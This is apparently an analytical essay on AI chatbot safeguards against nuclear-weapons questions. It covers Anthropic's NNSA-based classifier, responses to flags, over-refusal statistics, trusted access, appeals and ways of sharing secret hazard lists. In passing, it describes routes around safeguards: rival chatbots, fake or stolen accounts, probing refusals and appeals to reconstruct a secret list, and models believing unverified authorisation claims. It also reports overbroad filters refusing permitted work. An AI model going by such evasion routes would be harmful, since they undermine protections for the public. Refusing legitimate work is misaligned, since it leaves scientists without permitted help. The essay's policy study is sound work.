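A company could combine a fast check with a slow one by using two of the thresholds from the earlier example. Above the high threshold, the filter would block the answer at once, stopping 70 concerning conversations and 100 benign ones. Between the middle and high thresholds, the chatbot would answer and the summariser would review the conversation later. This group would contain 25 concerning conversations and 900 benign ones, and the summariser would clear all but about 9 of the benign ones. Users would get their answers without interruption in all 925 conversations, including the 25 concerning ones.

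## What happens after a flag, and who gets access

An accordion repairer asks the kite company's chatbot how far apart to set a row of reeds, and the classifier flags the question by mistake. If the company only records the flag, the repairer gets an answer and never learns of the mistake, but if it closes the account, the repairer loses a half-written manual and two years of letters to customers. The classifier's false-positive rate doesn't measure how much the filter harms innocent people, because the same mistake counts equally in both cases.

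### Six ways to respond

| Response | Protection gained | Cost to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Record the flag | Staff can find a pattern later, but the answer gets through | A stored record that the user doesn't know about |
| Send it to a human reviewer | Someone can consider the context before the company does anything harsher | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Refuse | The answer stops at once | No help, and often no explanation |
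| Hand the request to a weaker model | The user doesn't get what only the stronger model can do | A worse answer |
| Suspend the account | All use through that account ends | Loss of the service and of saved work |
| Inform the authorities | Police or intelligence services can act outside the chatbot | A possible investigation |

Recording a flag may be enough against slow projects. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. A reviewer who noticed the first flags within days could interrupt most of the work. The company admits that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough.

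A human reviewer can see that the reeds belong to an accordion. But if a reviewer of a conversation about nuclear technology couldn't tell whether a technical answer was correct, they would have to judge what the user wanted, because they couldn't judge how much the answer would help someone make a weapon.

Handing a flagged request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from abilities that only the newest model has. Claude Fable 5 handed flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and its successor, Fable 5.1, handed biology tasks to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much capability a scientist loses when a request is diverted. Handovers can also fail during long automated jobs. On one test of computer use, Fable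 5.1 scored zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened.

A nuclear version of this response would need an older model that gave no dangerous help on nuclear subjects. NNSA could tell Anthropic which models qualify, but outsiders couldn't check this because the test results are secret.

A company could also weaken answers without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this for requests to help build advanced AI models. Its first system card for Fable 5 said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion. Anthropic revised the plan two days after the launch, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. The revised safeguard hands requests to an Opus model, as Anthropic does with its other restrictions. Hidden weakening makes a filter harder to probe, but it would be dangerous for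 nuclear questions because a hospital physicist might rely on a deliberately poor answer about shielding.

When the danger is rare, suspending every flagged account can shut out many innocent users. If 9 percent of flags were correct, as in the earlier example, and each flag came from a different account, about ten innocent users would lose access for each concerning one. Suspension also does little to stop people who can open new accounts. Anthropic says that those who copy its models' abilities on an industrial scale often use thousands of fake accounts.

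Informing the authorities could do the most good and the most harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Anthropic did not mention referrals to NNSA or the police when it announced its nuclear classifier. A mistaken report about nuclear weapons could especially harm a foreign student with a visa or an engineer with a security clearance, even if investigators soon lost interest.

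Harsher responses should therefore require stronger evidence. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged conversation is concerning, *C* the harm that a response does to an innocent user, and *B* the additional harm it prevents if the user is dangerous. The response is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The company can't use one threshold for every response, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a refusal does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 100 units if the user is dangerous. The company should then refuse once *p*, the probability that the user is dangerous, exceeds about 1 percent. If suspending the account does 50 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents another 100 if the user is dangerous, the company should suspend it only if *p* exceeds about 33 percent. If a report to the police does 1,000 units of harm and prevents another 1,000, the company should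 make it only if *p* exceeds 50 percent.

### Monitoring or blocking?

In August 2025, Anthropic described its nuclear classifier as an "experimental addition" to the safeguards monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic. The announcement does not say that a flag stopped an answer. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), however, reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning nuclear conversations. Axios's headline, which said that the two organisations had teamed up to "spot" dangerous chats, was closer to the announcement.

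It is unclear what the classifier does now. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, says that NNSA's evaluations inform "targeted safety measures", but its section on nuclear risks doesn't say whether these include the classifier or whether any of them block answers. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, has headings for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks, but none for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's October summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (2026) describe automated filters that detect and block attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, but don't mention a nuclear filter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), has headings for biological threats and cyber, but no nuclear heading among its main risk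 sections.

The last clear description of how Anthropic uses the classifier is from 2025. Since then, Anthropic might have kept using it as a monitor, started using it to block, or dropped it. In any case, Claude's training could still lead it to refuse a nuclear question.

### How often innocent people are stopped

A good test of over-blocking pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, did this in *FORTRESS* (2025). Experts wrote 500 prompts designed to draw out harmful help on subjects including nuclear weapons. Graders checked the answers to these prompts against lists of four to seven yes-or-no questions. A higher risk score means the model gave more dangerous help.

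| Model | Risk score (out of 100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 22% |
| OpenAI o1 | 22 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | Almost none |

The models that helped least with harmful prompts also refused harmless prompts most often. But OpenAI's o1 was nearly as cautious as Claude with harmful prompts and refused about a quarter as many harmless ones.

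A newer comparison shows that a developer can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Anthropic gave its models 61 harmful coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and ran each ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6 percent of the harmful requests and helped with 88.7 percent of the permitted ones. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, refused 84.3 percent and helped with 98.9 percent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused the fewest malicious requests.

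Both tests measured how the models themselves behave. A separate filter can stop a request that the model would have answered, so a model that rarely refuses can still be frustrating to use. The biology filters on Fable 5 are the best-known case. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that they sent users to the older model for a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions. Mowshowitz is not a biologist, but scientists also had reason to complain about the launch filters. Anthropic acknowledged in September that customers had given feedback on the safeguards.

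The company's improvements have helped people who ask basic questions, such as how vaccines work, much more than virologists, who may not notice a difference. Anthropic says the 85 percent reduction in August applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model, and Constantin reports that virology and toxicology remain restricted.

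In cybersecurity, Anthropic says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session. This is partly because Fable is better at recognizing harmless requests and partly because the company now lets it look for software vulnerabilities, which earlier rules did not allow. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" in its cybersecurity filters, accepting some over-blocking while it works on false positives.

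Relative improvements are also hard to interpret without a starting rate. If the launch filters stopped 60 of every 100 harmless medical questions, an 85 percent reduction would leave 9 blocked, which a doctor would find annoying. If they stopped 10, it would leave 1.5, which a doctor might never notice.

### What carries over to nuclear subjects

The paired design of *FORTRESS* would suit a nuclear filter well, and some of its prompts cover nuclear topics. Its percentages would not apply to such a filter, because they measure how often older models refused prompts, not how often a separate classifier flagged them.

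A nuclear filter would probably also affect specialists more than other users, because a reactor engineer's ordinary work, like a biologist's, sounds more like weapons work than a student's homework does. If the filter made as many mistakes on specialist questions as Anthropic's chemical classifiers did, engineers would soon stop using the chatbot for those questions.

The biology case also shows how much a company can learn from angry users. Users could see when the Fable filters stopped them, so they could complain publicly and give examples. A silent nuclear monitor flags users without their knowledge, so the lack of complaints about Anthropic's nuclear classifier is weak evidence that it makes few mistakes.

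### The same model with fewer restrictions

Trusted access gives verified users a model with fewer restrictions, so a company can keep strict filters for everyone else. Anthropic now sells one model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser filters in those fields.

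Anthropic made individual exceptions before it had these programmes. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says it let some customers use models without the real-time classifiers if their business required it. Staff vetted each customer by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

The last check matters because anyone who steals an exempt organisation's login can use its exemption. If a kite museum gets permission to ask about reeds and then leaves its password on a public website, any builder can use the museum's account to ask about them. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for stolen access keys, especially those of exempt organisations. It considers misuse of exemptions unlikely but lists it as one way someone could get around its safeguards.

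Users can now get access to Mythos through two programs, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed the life sciences program with the US government and says it relaxes only the filters that interfere with professional life-sciences work. A vaccine researcher in that program would presumably still face the usual filters on nuclear questions.

Checks on a user's authorisation have to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type "I work for the kite inspectorate" and a model may believe it. In tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

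OpenAI has similar programmes. George Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* compares Anthropic's cybersecurity programme to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in which he had also enrolled. For biology, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program in 2025, which offered less restricted models to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence.

People who can't get trusted access can sometimes use a less capable model with looser filters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower biology filters than Opus 5.5 because Anthropic judged them less useful for developing new weapons. An unverified biologist may therefore get more help with a research question from a cheaper model than from a more capable one.

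### Who tends to be left out

The early programmes favoured established American organisations. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Upstox reported that access would go to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity initiative, and later to selected life-sciences researchers. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, but that it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. By November it had expanded both verification programmes. Some foreign organisations were included, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page mentions an expansion of Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

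A small institution, such as a college with two biology lecturers, may do nothing dangerous and still have no good answers to questions about how it stores passwords and who can see confidential data. A large drug company has a security department that can answer them.

Students and independent researchers often have nobody to vouch for them. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists doesn't give access to Mythos, but its sponsorship system shows one way to include students. The applicant must be a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group, or hold an equivalent post at an academic or nonprofit institution. Once Anthropic has verified the leader, he or she can add other researchers in the lab. A trusted access programme could work the same way, with the leader responsible for the students. Amateurs and scientists between jobs would still be left out.

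Neither of Anthropic's two programmes is for nuclear work. If the company began to block nuclear conversations, a reactor engineer would need a new programme. Some applicants would be easy to check, such as the operator of a licensed power station or the staff of a university's nuclear engineering department. Historians of the Cold War, journalists and arms control analysts would be harder to check because they have no licence or laboratory to show, and they ask some of the most alarming questions.

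Foreign researchers would probably face more obstacles in the nuclear field than they do in biology. Export rules on nuclear technology might require a company to check applicants' nationality as well as their employer. Many people who study how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are not American, and an American-only programme would exclude them.

### An appeal against a hidden rule

A user who disagrees with a refusal usually wants to know which rule the company applied. For cybersecurity, Anthropic can at least name the tasks it redirects, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and writing programs that exploit a vulnerability. A security tester can then see whether the filter made a mistake, and can object if the rule itself seems wrong.

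The accordion repairer would have a harder time. His question was flagged under the entry "asks how far apart to set reeds on a frame that flies". If he could read the entry, he could reply that accordions don't fly. But the list is controlled information, so the company can tell him only that his question seemed to concern a restricted subject. He can only insist that he is honest, and a kite builder would do the same.

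Another reason for the company to say little is that appeals, like refusals, can reveal what is on the list. Someone who received an explanation for each of many refusals could gradually reconstruct the list.

Anthropic could make appeals fairer without publishing entries. An employee authorised to see the list could compare the entry with the conversation and look for any obvious mistake on the user's behalf. British courts do something similar in some cases involving secret evidence. They appoint a lawyer, called a special advocate, who can see the evidence and argue for the excluded party but normally can't discuss it with them. A chatbot company could hardly afford a lawyer for every refusal, but an employee who had not worked on the filter could do much the same in a few minutes.

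The user could give context instead of asking "why did you refuse?" The repairer, for example, could send a photograph of the workshop or a link to its website. The employee could then see that the flag was wrong without revealing anything. This favors people with websites and workshops, much as trusted access does.

The company should also count the successful appeals for each entry. If 40 of the 50 users who appealed against entry 12 repaired accordions, the inspectors would know that the entry needed rewriting. The company could publish the total number of appeals and the share that succeeded without identifying any entry. This would reveal much less than explaining each decision, but would still show whether appeals ever changed anything.

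None of this works if the user never learns about the flag. Under silent monitoring, innocent people avoid a refusal but can't correct a mistaken flag. The company should let users respond to old flags before using them to decide whether to suspend an account.

### Scanning by secret criteria

Anthropic's privacy arrangements for the nuclear classifier were fairly careful. The company applied the list itself, on its own computers, so NNSA did not need to see users' conversations. There is also a good reason to keep the list secret, since publishing it could help weapon makers.

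The classifier examines private conversations, and users can't read the criteria, so they have to trust that the list covers only nuclear weapons. If an official added an entry about protests at weapons laboratories, users would have no way to notice. Anthropic's staff could notice because they can read the list, which is an advantage of a controlled list over a classified one. They could object to the entry or refuse to use it, but they might not be allowed to tell the public what it covered.

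The flags raised by news from the Middle East show that this is a practical worry. The classifier flagged conversations about a war, a political subject, though nobody intended it to. Anthropic found and reported the mistake itself; otherwise, outsiders would probably never have known.

Apple faced a similar objection in 2021, when it proposed to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a secret database of known child abuse images. Critics feared that a government could add political images to the database. Apple replied that it would use only entries submitted independently by at least two child safety organisations working under different governments. It later abandoned the plan. The same safeguard would be hard to apply to a nuclear list, because governments guard their nuclear knowledge closely, even from allies. But an official from another part of the US government could read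 the list and say publicly whether every entry concerned nuclear weapons.

Reviewing a pattern of conversations requires storing them, which raises a separate objection. With Fable 5, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company said it would use the data only for safety and security, would not train models on it and would then delete it, according to Upstox. Even 30 days may be too long for the many businesses that have promised their clients that no outside company will keep their information.

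Anthropic changed course in September 2026 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which business customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic says this gives customers the same privacy as if Anthropic kept no data, while still letting Anthropic detect misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without data retention.

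This answers much of the objection for businesses, but it would work poorly with a controlled list. If the nuclear classifier flagged a conversation at a hospital, the hospital's reviewer would see the conversation but probably not the list. The reviewer might recognise a colleague's ordinary work on radiotherapy, which would often be enough to clear the flag, but would have to guess about an unfamiliar technical question. The hospital could ask Anthropic for help, but then someone at Anthropic would have to read the conversation after all.

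Private individuals don't have this option, because the new system is for enterprise customers. Their employer can't review the conversation for them, and most of them would not want that.

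## Getting the list to other companies

Anthropic's filter screens only conversations with Claude. If the kite company's chatbot refuses to discuss reed spacing, a builder can try a rival's chatbot a minute later, so the inspectors would like every company to have their list. But each new copy makes a leak more likely, and the chatbot where the list would help most may belong to a company the inspectors don't trust.

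### What Anthropic offered

In November 2024, before the list existed, Anthropic told Axios that it would share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025, it promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and said it was "making these resources available" to other leading AI companies. Marina Favaro later told WIRED that Anthropic hoped the classifier would become a voluntary industry standard.

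It is unclear what "these resources" were. Anthropic could describe its procedure to anyone, but the list came from NNSA, and a company that receives controlled information usually can't share it with a competitor. The classifier falls between the procedure and the list, since Anthropic built it but a rival with a copy could work out part of the list. Anthropic hoped that other developers would build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests that each would need its own agreement with the agency.

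The Frontier Model Forum has not announced a shared list or a standard. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) briefly mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's as an example. It reports on workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Participants discussed the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials rather than weapons development, because progress on weapons development would require highly classified information. The Forum also wants to design shared tests that use no sensitive or classified information. These choices are sensible for an industry body, but they leave out the subject that NNSA's list covers.

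Companies may have shared more in private. The Frontier Model Forum releases material from its nuclear workstream only after expert review, so members could exchange a list without outsiders knowing. A secret exchange could still make chatbots safer, but it would be a weak standard because outsiders couldn't tell which companies followed it.

### What other developers have reported

Anthropic is the only company publicly known to use NNSA's list. There is no documented use of it at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or xAI.

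OpenAI's documents suggest why a company might not have asked for the list. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI said it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's help. When it revised its safety framework in 2025, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk a "research category", its term for risks that could be severe but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

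OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with newer laws in California and the European Union, takes a similar view. OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that a weapon maker would also need hard-to-get material and equipment. The framework has a single scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its description of the level for serious help to novices mentions only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

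OpenAI had the contacts to obtain a list. When it announced a partnership with the national laboratories, it expected the work to lead to safety collaborations on nuclear and other weapons risks, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*. By August 2025 its models were running on a classified network at NNSA's Los Alamos laboratory, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). OpenAI later signed a memorandum with the department on sharing information. But scientists were using the Los Alamos models for research, not to screen the public's conversations.

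A company could be using the list without saying so. But the list's control rules probably don't explain the silence, because Anthropic announced its own use of the list without publishing any entries.

### Who might be unable to receive it

Even if NNSA wanted to help, a foreign developer would need an agreement with the US government, and might also need the Energy Secretary's permission if the list contained export-controlled technology. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the secrecy of nuclear security information varies by country and facility, so a company with offices in several countries could face several sets of rules for one document.

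A British or French company could ask its own government, which has built nuclear weapons and has experts who could write a list. A Canadian company has no domestic weapons laboratory to ask, so it might have to rely on public information or hope that the US government would make an exception for an ally.

A small American company would have fewer legal problems but might not be able to afford the work. Suppose that secure storage, staff training and classifier maintenance cost $500,000 a year. That is 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but a company with $5 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it guarding against a danger that its users may never present.

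NNSA's experts also have limited time. If they needed two weeks to check one company's test results, one round for 30 companies would take more than a year. The agency would probably start with the companies that have the most capable models and the most users. That order is reasonable, but it gives a weapon maker a reason to choose a smaller company's chatbot.

Many small companies don't need the list themselves, because they build their products on a larger company's model. If the larger company screens all its traffic, its filter also checks conversations with the small companies' users. The list would be of little use to companies that publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without a filter.

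### The break in 2026

A dispute over a military contract caused problems for the partnership between NNSA and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Salem reported that in late February 2026, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for an agreement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

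The order also covered NNSA, and an agency spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department's review included all existing contracts with Anthropic. Salem described "potential implications" for NNSA and mentioned the classifier but did not report that work on it had stopped. Neither side has published the outcome of the review.

The department stood to lose more than the filter, because Anthropic had also expanded access to Claude at Lawrence Livermore, another NNSA laboratory, for research that included nuclear deterrence.

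The order might not have prevented every kind of cooperation. NNSA would clearly be using Anthropic's technology if it tested a new version of Claude on its own computers, but it would not have to use that technology to send the company a revised list. Still, few officials would want to rely on this distinction a week after the president had denounced the company by name.

By June, the government had gradually become less hostile to Anthropic, according to Gizmodo, though the two sides were fighting over the blacklisting in court. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House led this change. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. It required the company to prevent foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline until 1 July.

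The later dispute involved a different department and had no obvious connection to nuclear weapons. No public information shows whether NNSA's work with Anthropic stopped in March or, if it did, whether it has since resumed.

Only one company is known to have had the list, so a dispute over military contracts was enough to put the whole project in doubt. If five companies had been using it in February, NNSA could have kept improving it with the other four.

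### Running a filter without updates

Anthropic can keep the classifier running without NNSA's help. The company could lose the right to keep the list if its agreement with NNSA requires it to return controlled documents, but the terms are not public. The trained classifier would still work without the list.

Anthropic can also fix some mistakes by itself. When the classifier flagged conversations about the news, the company identified the false alarms without needing a weapons expert. Its engineers can change the threshold or adapt the classifier to a new version of Claude.

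Other companies can't write new indicators with the same authority, or find out from NNSA whether a new model gives more dangerous answers than the last one. The physics of nuclear weapons changes slowly, so the list may remain useful for years, but chatbots change much faster. A list written for the models of 2025 may leave out tasks that only later models can do, such as running a long series of calculations without supervision.

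The company might not notice the classifier getting worse. Suppose it catches 94.8 percent of concerning conversations today, and each year 5 percent of the conversations it would otherwise still catch shift to subjects it doesn't recognise. After four years it would catch about 77 percent, but it would still score 94.8 percent on the prompts NNSA checked in 2025.

### What the government tests now

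The newest federal testing arrangements don't cover this. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for assessing the most advanced models before release. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework was complete, participation was voluntary and the tests measured whether models could carry out cyberattacks.

The tests are classified. If a model's hacking ability passes a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the model goes to selected "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model that gave excellent advice on nuclear weapons but was poor at hacking would not meet this threshold, so nuclear testing still depends on NNSA's own programme and on separate agreements between developers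 and government testers.

The Federation of American Scientists also criticises the government for not publishing criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write them. NNSA could likewise publish criteria for receiving its list, so that small companies would know in advance what storage and staff checks it required and could decide whether applying was worth the cost.

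### Lists that anyone can read

Other fields give companies lists of hazards in different ways, and the simplest is to publish them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, sorts chemicals into three public schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with few or no peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large quantities. Factories that handle these chemicals may have to declare them and accept inspections, depending on the schedule and the amount.

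The United States also publishes a list of several dozen "select agents", germs and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory that wants to keep one must generally register with the government, and its staff must pass a security check.

Governments publish these lists because factories and laboratories have to obey them. A factory can't declare a chemical if it doesn't know the chemical is on the schedule. Chatbot users don't have to comply with NNSA's list, so the agency can keep it from them without making any rule impossible to follow.

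Anyone can use a public list, including a two-person company in Canada. It also gives companies in different countries the same starting point. But people who want to avoid control can see what it leaves out, and changing an international list can be slow. In 2019, the members of the chemical weapons treaty agreed to add a group of nerve agents to its list, more than a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

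These lists name specific things, so a chemist can look up a compound and find out whether it is on a schedule. In a chatbot, the names would have the usual drawbacks of keywords. For example, the select agent list includes the bacterium that causes anthrax, and a filter that flagged every mention of it would also flag ordinary veterinary coursework.

There are also public nuclear lists. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group publish lists of equipment and materials whose export they control. A company without access to NNSA's list could use these to recognise conversations that need a closer look, but they would help much less in deciding which of those conversations were concerning.

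### A database for members

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to Anthropic's. A customer sends a sequence of genetic letters and receives the physical DNA by post. Several of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen both orders and customers. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity.

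Members compare orders with a members-only database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If an order resembles an entry, an expert considers whether the match matters and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. A match alone proves little, because many genes in dangerous organisms also occur in harmless relatives.

The consortium saves each company the work of compiling its own database, and members can correct the shared one as they learn. It has no power over companies that don't join, which may charge less because they don't pay for screening. A customer whom a member turns away can try one of them, much as a kite builder refused by one chatbot can try another.

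The Frontier Model Forum could do something similar. NNSA would approve the members and give them one list, and each company would build its own classifier from it. If Anthropic learned that an entry caused false alarms during a war, the other members could correct their filters without seeing anyone's conversations. Members would need permission to exchange controlled information, and one careless company could leak the list and compromise it for every member.

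### Matching without revealing the list

Companies that make DNA don't want to show customers' orders to a screening service, because the sequences may be trade secrets. The people who compile a database of hazards don't want to give it to every company. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit, runs a free system that lets a company check an order against the database without either side seeing the other's data.

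The company's software first cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. An order of 3,000 letters contains 2,971 pieces of 30 letters each. The software then scrambles every piece, and the system checks the scrambled pieces against a database of hazards scrambled in the same way.

A small example shows the arithmetic. All the numbers are remainders after division by 23. Real systems use far larger numbers.

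1. A public rule turns each piece of DNA into a number. Suppose that a dangerous piece becomes 3. SecureDNA raises it to a secret power, here 7. The result is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the database stores 2.
2. A customer orders the same piece, and the company's software also gets 3. It picks a random power, here 4, and calculates 81, which leaves 12. It sends 12 to the servers that hold the secret power. They don't know the random power, so they can't tell which piece the 12 came from.
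3. The servers raise 12 to the power of 7, which leaves 16, and send this back.
4. The software undoes its own scrambling. Raising a number to the power of 3 reverses the power of 4 here, because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps and 4 × 3 is one more than 11. The result is 4,096, which leaves 2.
5. The software sends 2 to the database, which reports a match.

No single server needs to know the secret power, so a thief who broke into one server would not have the whole secret. One server could hold 5 and another 2, which add up to 7. The first turns 12 into 18, and the second turns it into 6. Multiplying these gives 108, which leaves 16, as before.

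This method finds only exact matches. If the customer's piece had become 4 instead of 3, the final number would have been 8, and no one could tell from 8 and 2 that the original numbers were neighbours. SecureDNA deals with this by adding likely variants of dangerous pieces to the database in advance. Its developers reported in 2024 that they had tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China.

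Adding variants in advance is much harder for conversation. Suppose the kite inspectors stored the question "how far apart should I set the reeds on my kite?" If eight of its words each had five possible wordings, there would be 390,625 versions, not counting changes in word order or translations. The inspectors also couldn't store a follow-up such as "and how big should the gaps be?", because it is harmless in most conversations.

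Scrambling would also protect a list of nuclear subjects less well than a list of DNA sequences. There are about a billion billion possible DNA sequences of 30 letters, so random guessing is hopeless. There are far fewer subjects that a weapons laboratory might watch for, and someone patient could test candidates from a textbook's index one by one.

A company could try to solve the wording problem by having a model assign each conversation to one of 1,000 numbered subjects, then matching only the number in secret. But anyone with access could soon test all 1,000 numbers. The matching also couldn't separate a historian's conversation from a weapon maker's if both fell under the same subject.

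### China's keyword libraries

China's standard for generative AI services requires each company to write its own list. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it when deciding whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

The company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 kinds of risk. Eight of these concern content such as incitement to subversion, terrorism or pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine concern discrimination and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses which of the risks most of the keywords cover.

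The standard also limits over-blocking. The company must write at least 500 test questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about sensitive subjects such as history, religion and China's political system. In tests on at least 300 questions of each kind, the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

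A limit on wrongful refusals is a good idea, and Anthropic's published test of its nuclear classifier didn't include one. But 5 percent is lenient when the danger is rare. In the earlier example of a million nuclear conversations, 100 of them concerning, a filter that only just met both limits would stop 95 concerning conversations and about 50,000 benign ones, so only about 0.2 percent of its refusals would be correct.

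The test is also small. A chatbot can wrongly refuse 15 of 300 questions and pass. If its true rate of wrong refusals were 6 percent, it would still have more than a one in four chance of passing.

This approach doesn't require the government to share any secrets, and even a small company can follow it. The company's staff can guess fairly well which words will worry officials on political subjects, but on nuclear weapons they could easily write 10,000 keywords and still leave out the equivalent of reed spacing.

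### What would suit a chatbot

| Method | Who can read the list | How well it handles new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Published list | Everyone | Poorly if used as keywords; better if a model reads it |
| Members' database | Approved companies | Well, if each company trains a classifier from it |
| Encrypted matching | Its compilers | Poorly, unless they can predict the variants |
| Company's own keyword library | The company that wrote it | Poorly |

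A members' list suits free-form conversation best, because each company can turn the entries into a classifier that takes context into account. Members should also share some test prompts, including difficult benign ones. China's limits on refusals are a useful precedent, although a nuclear filter would need a much lower limit and many more test questions.

A members' list would still leave out most small and foreign companies. They could use a shared classifier instead. A Canadian company could train a simple first check on public text to recognise nuclear subjects, then send only the flagged conversations to a classifier in an enclave, the kind of sealed computer that Google used for its double-blind tests. The enclave would return a label without revealing the list to the company or the conversation to the operator.

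The operator would have to limit the number of queries, or a dishonest company could use the labels to work out the list. Companies would also have trouble with appeals, because none of their staff could look up why the classifier had flagged someone.

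## Whether the filter reduces nuclear risk

A filter can work as intended without preventing anything. It makes a nuclear weapon less likely only if someone who wants one asks the chatbot for help, the chatbot is able to give help that is hard to find elsewhere, the filter detects the request, and the refusal changes what the person can do next.

Suppose 100 people set out to build humming kites. Thirty of them ask the kite company's chatbot, which could give ten of them help they would struggle to find elsewhere. The filter stops nine of those ten, but six of the nine get the same help from another chatbot, so the filter delays three of the 100 builders. A perfect filter would do only slightly better, delaying 3.3 builders if two thirds of those it stopped still went elsewhere. If other chatbots also refused, and only two of the nine found another source, the original filter would delay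 seven.

These numbers are invented. The only public number for the nuclear case is the detection rate from Anthropic's small synthetic test. Detection is the part of the chain that engineers can most easily improve, and the other parts may matter more.

### Who would ask

Anthropic wrote that its classifier had caught concerning content in real use, but the only example it gave came from its own red teamers. There is no public evidence that anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon has asked Claude for help. That absence is weak evidence that nobody has, since Anthropic and the government would both have reasons to keep a real case secret.

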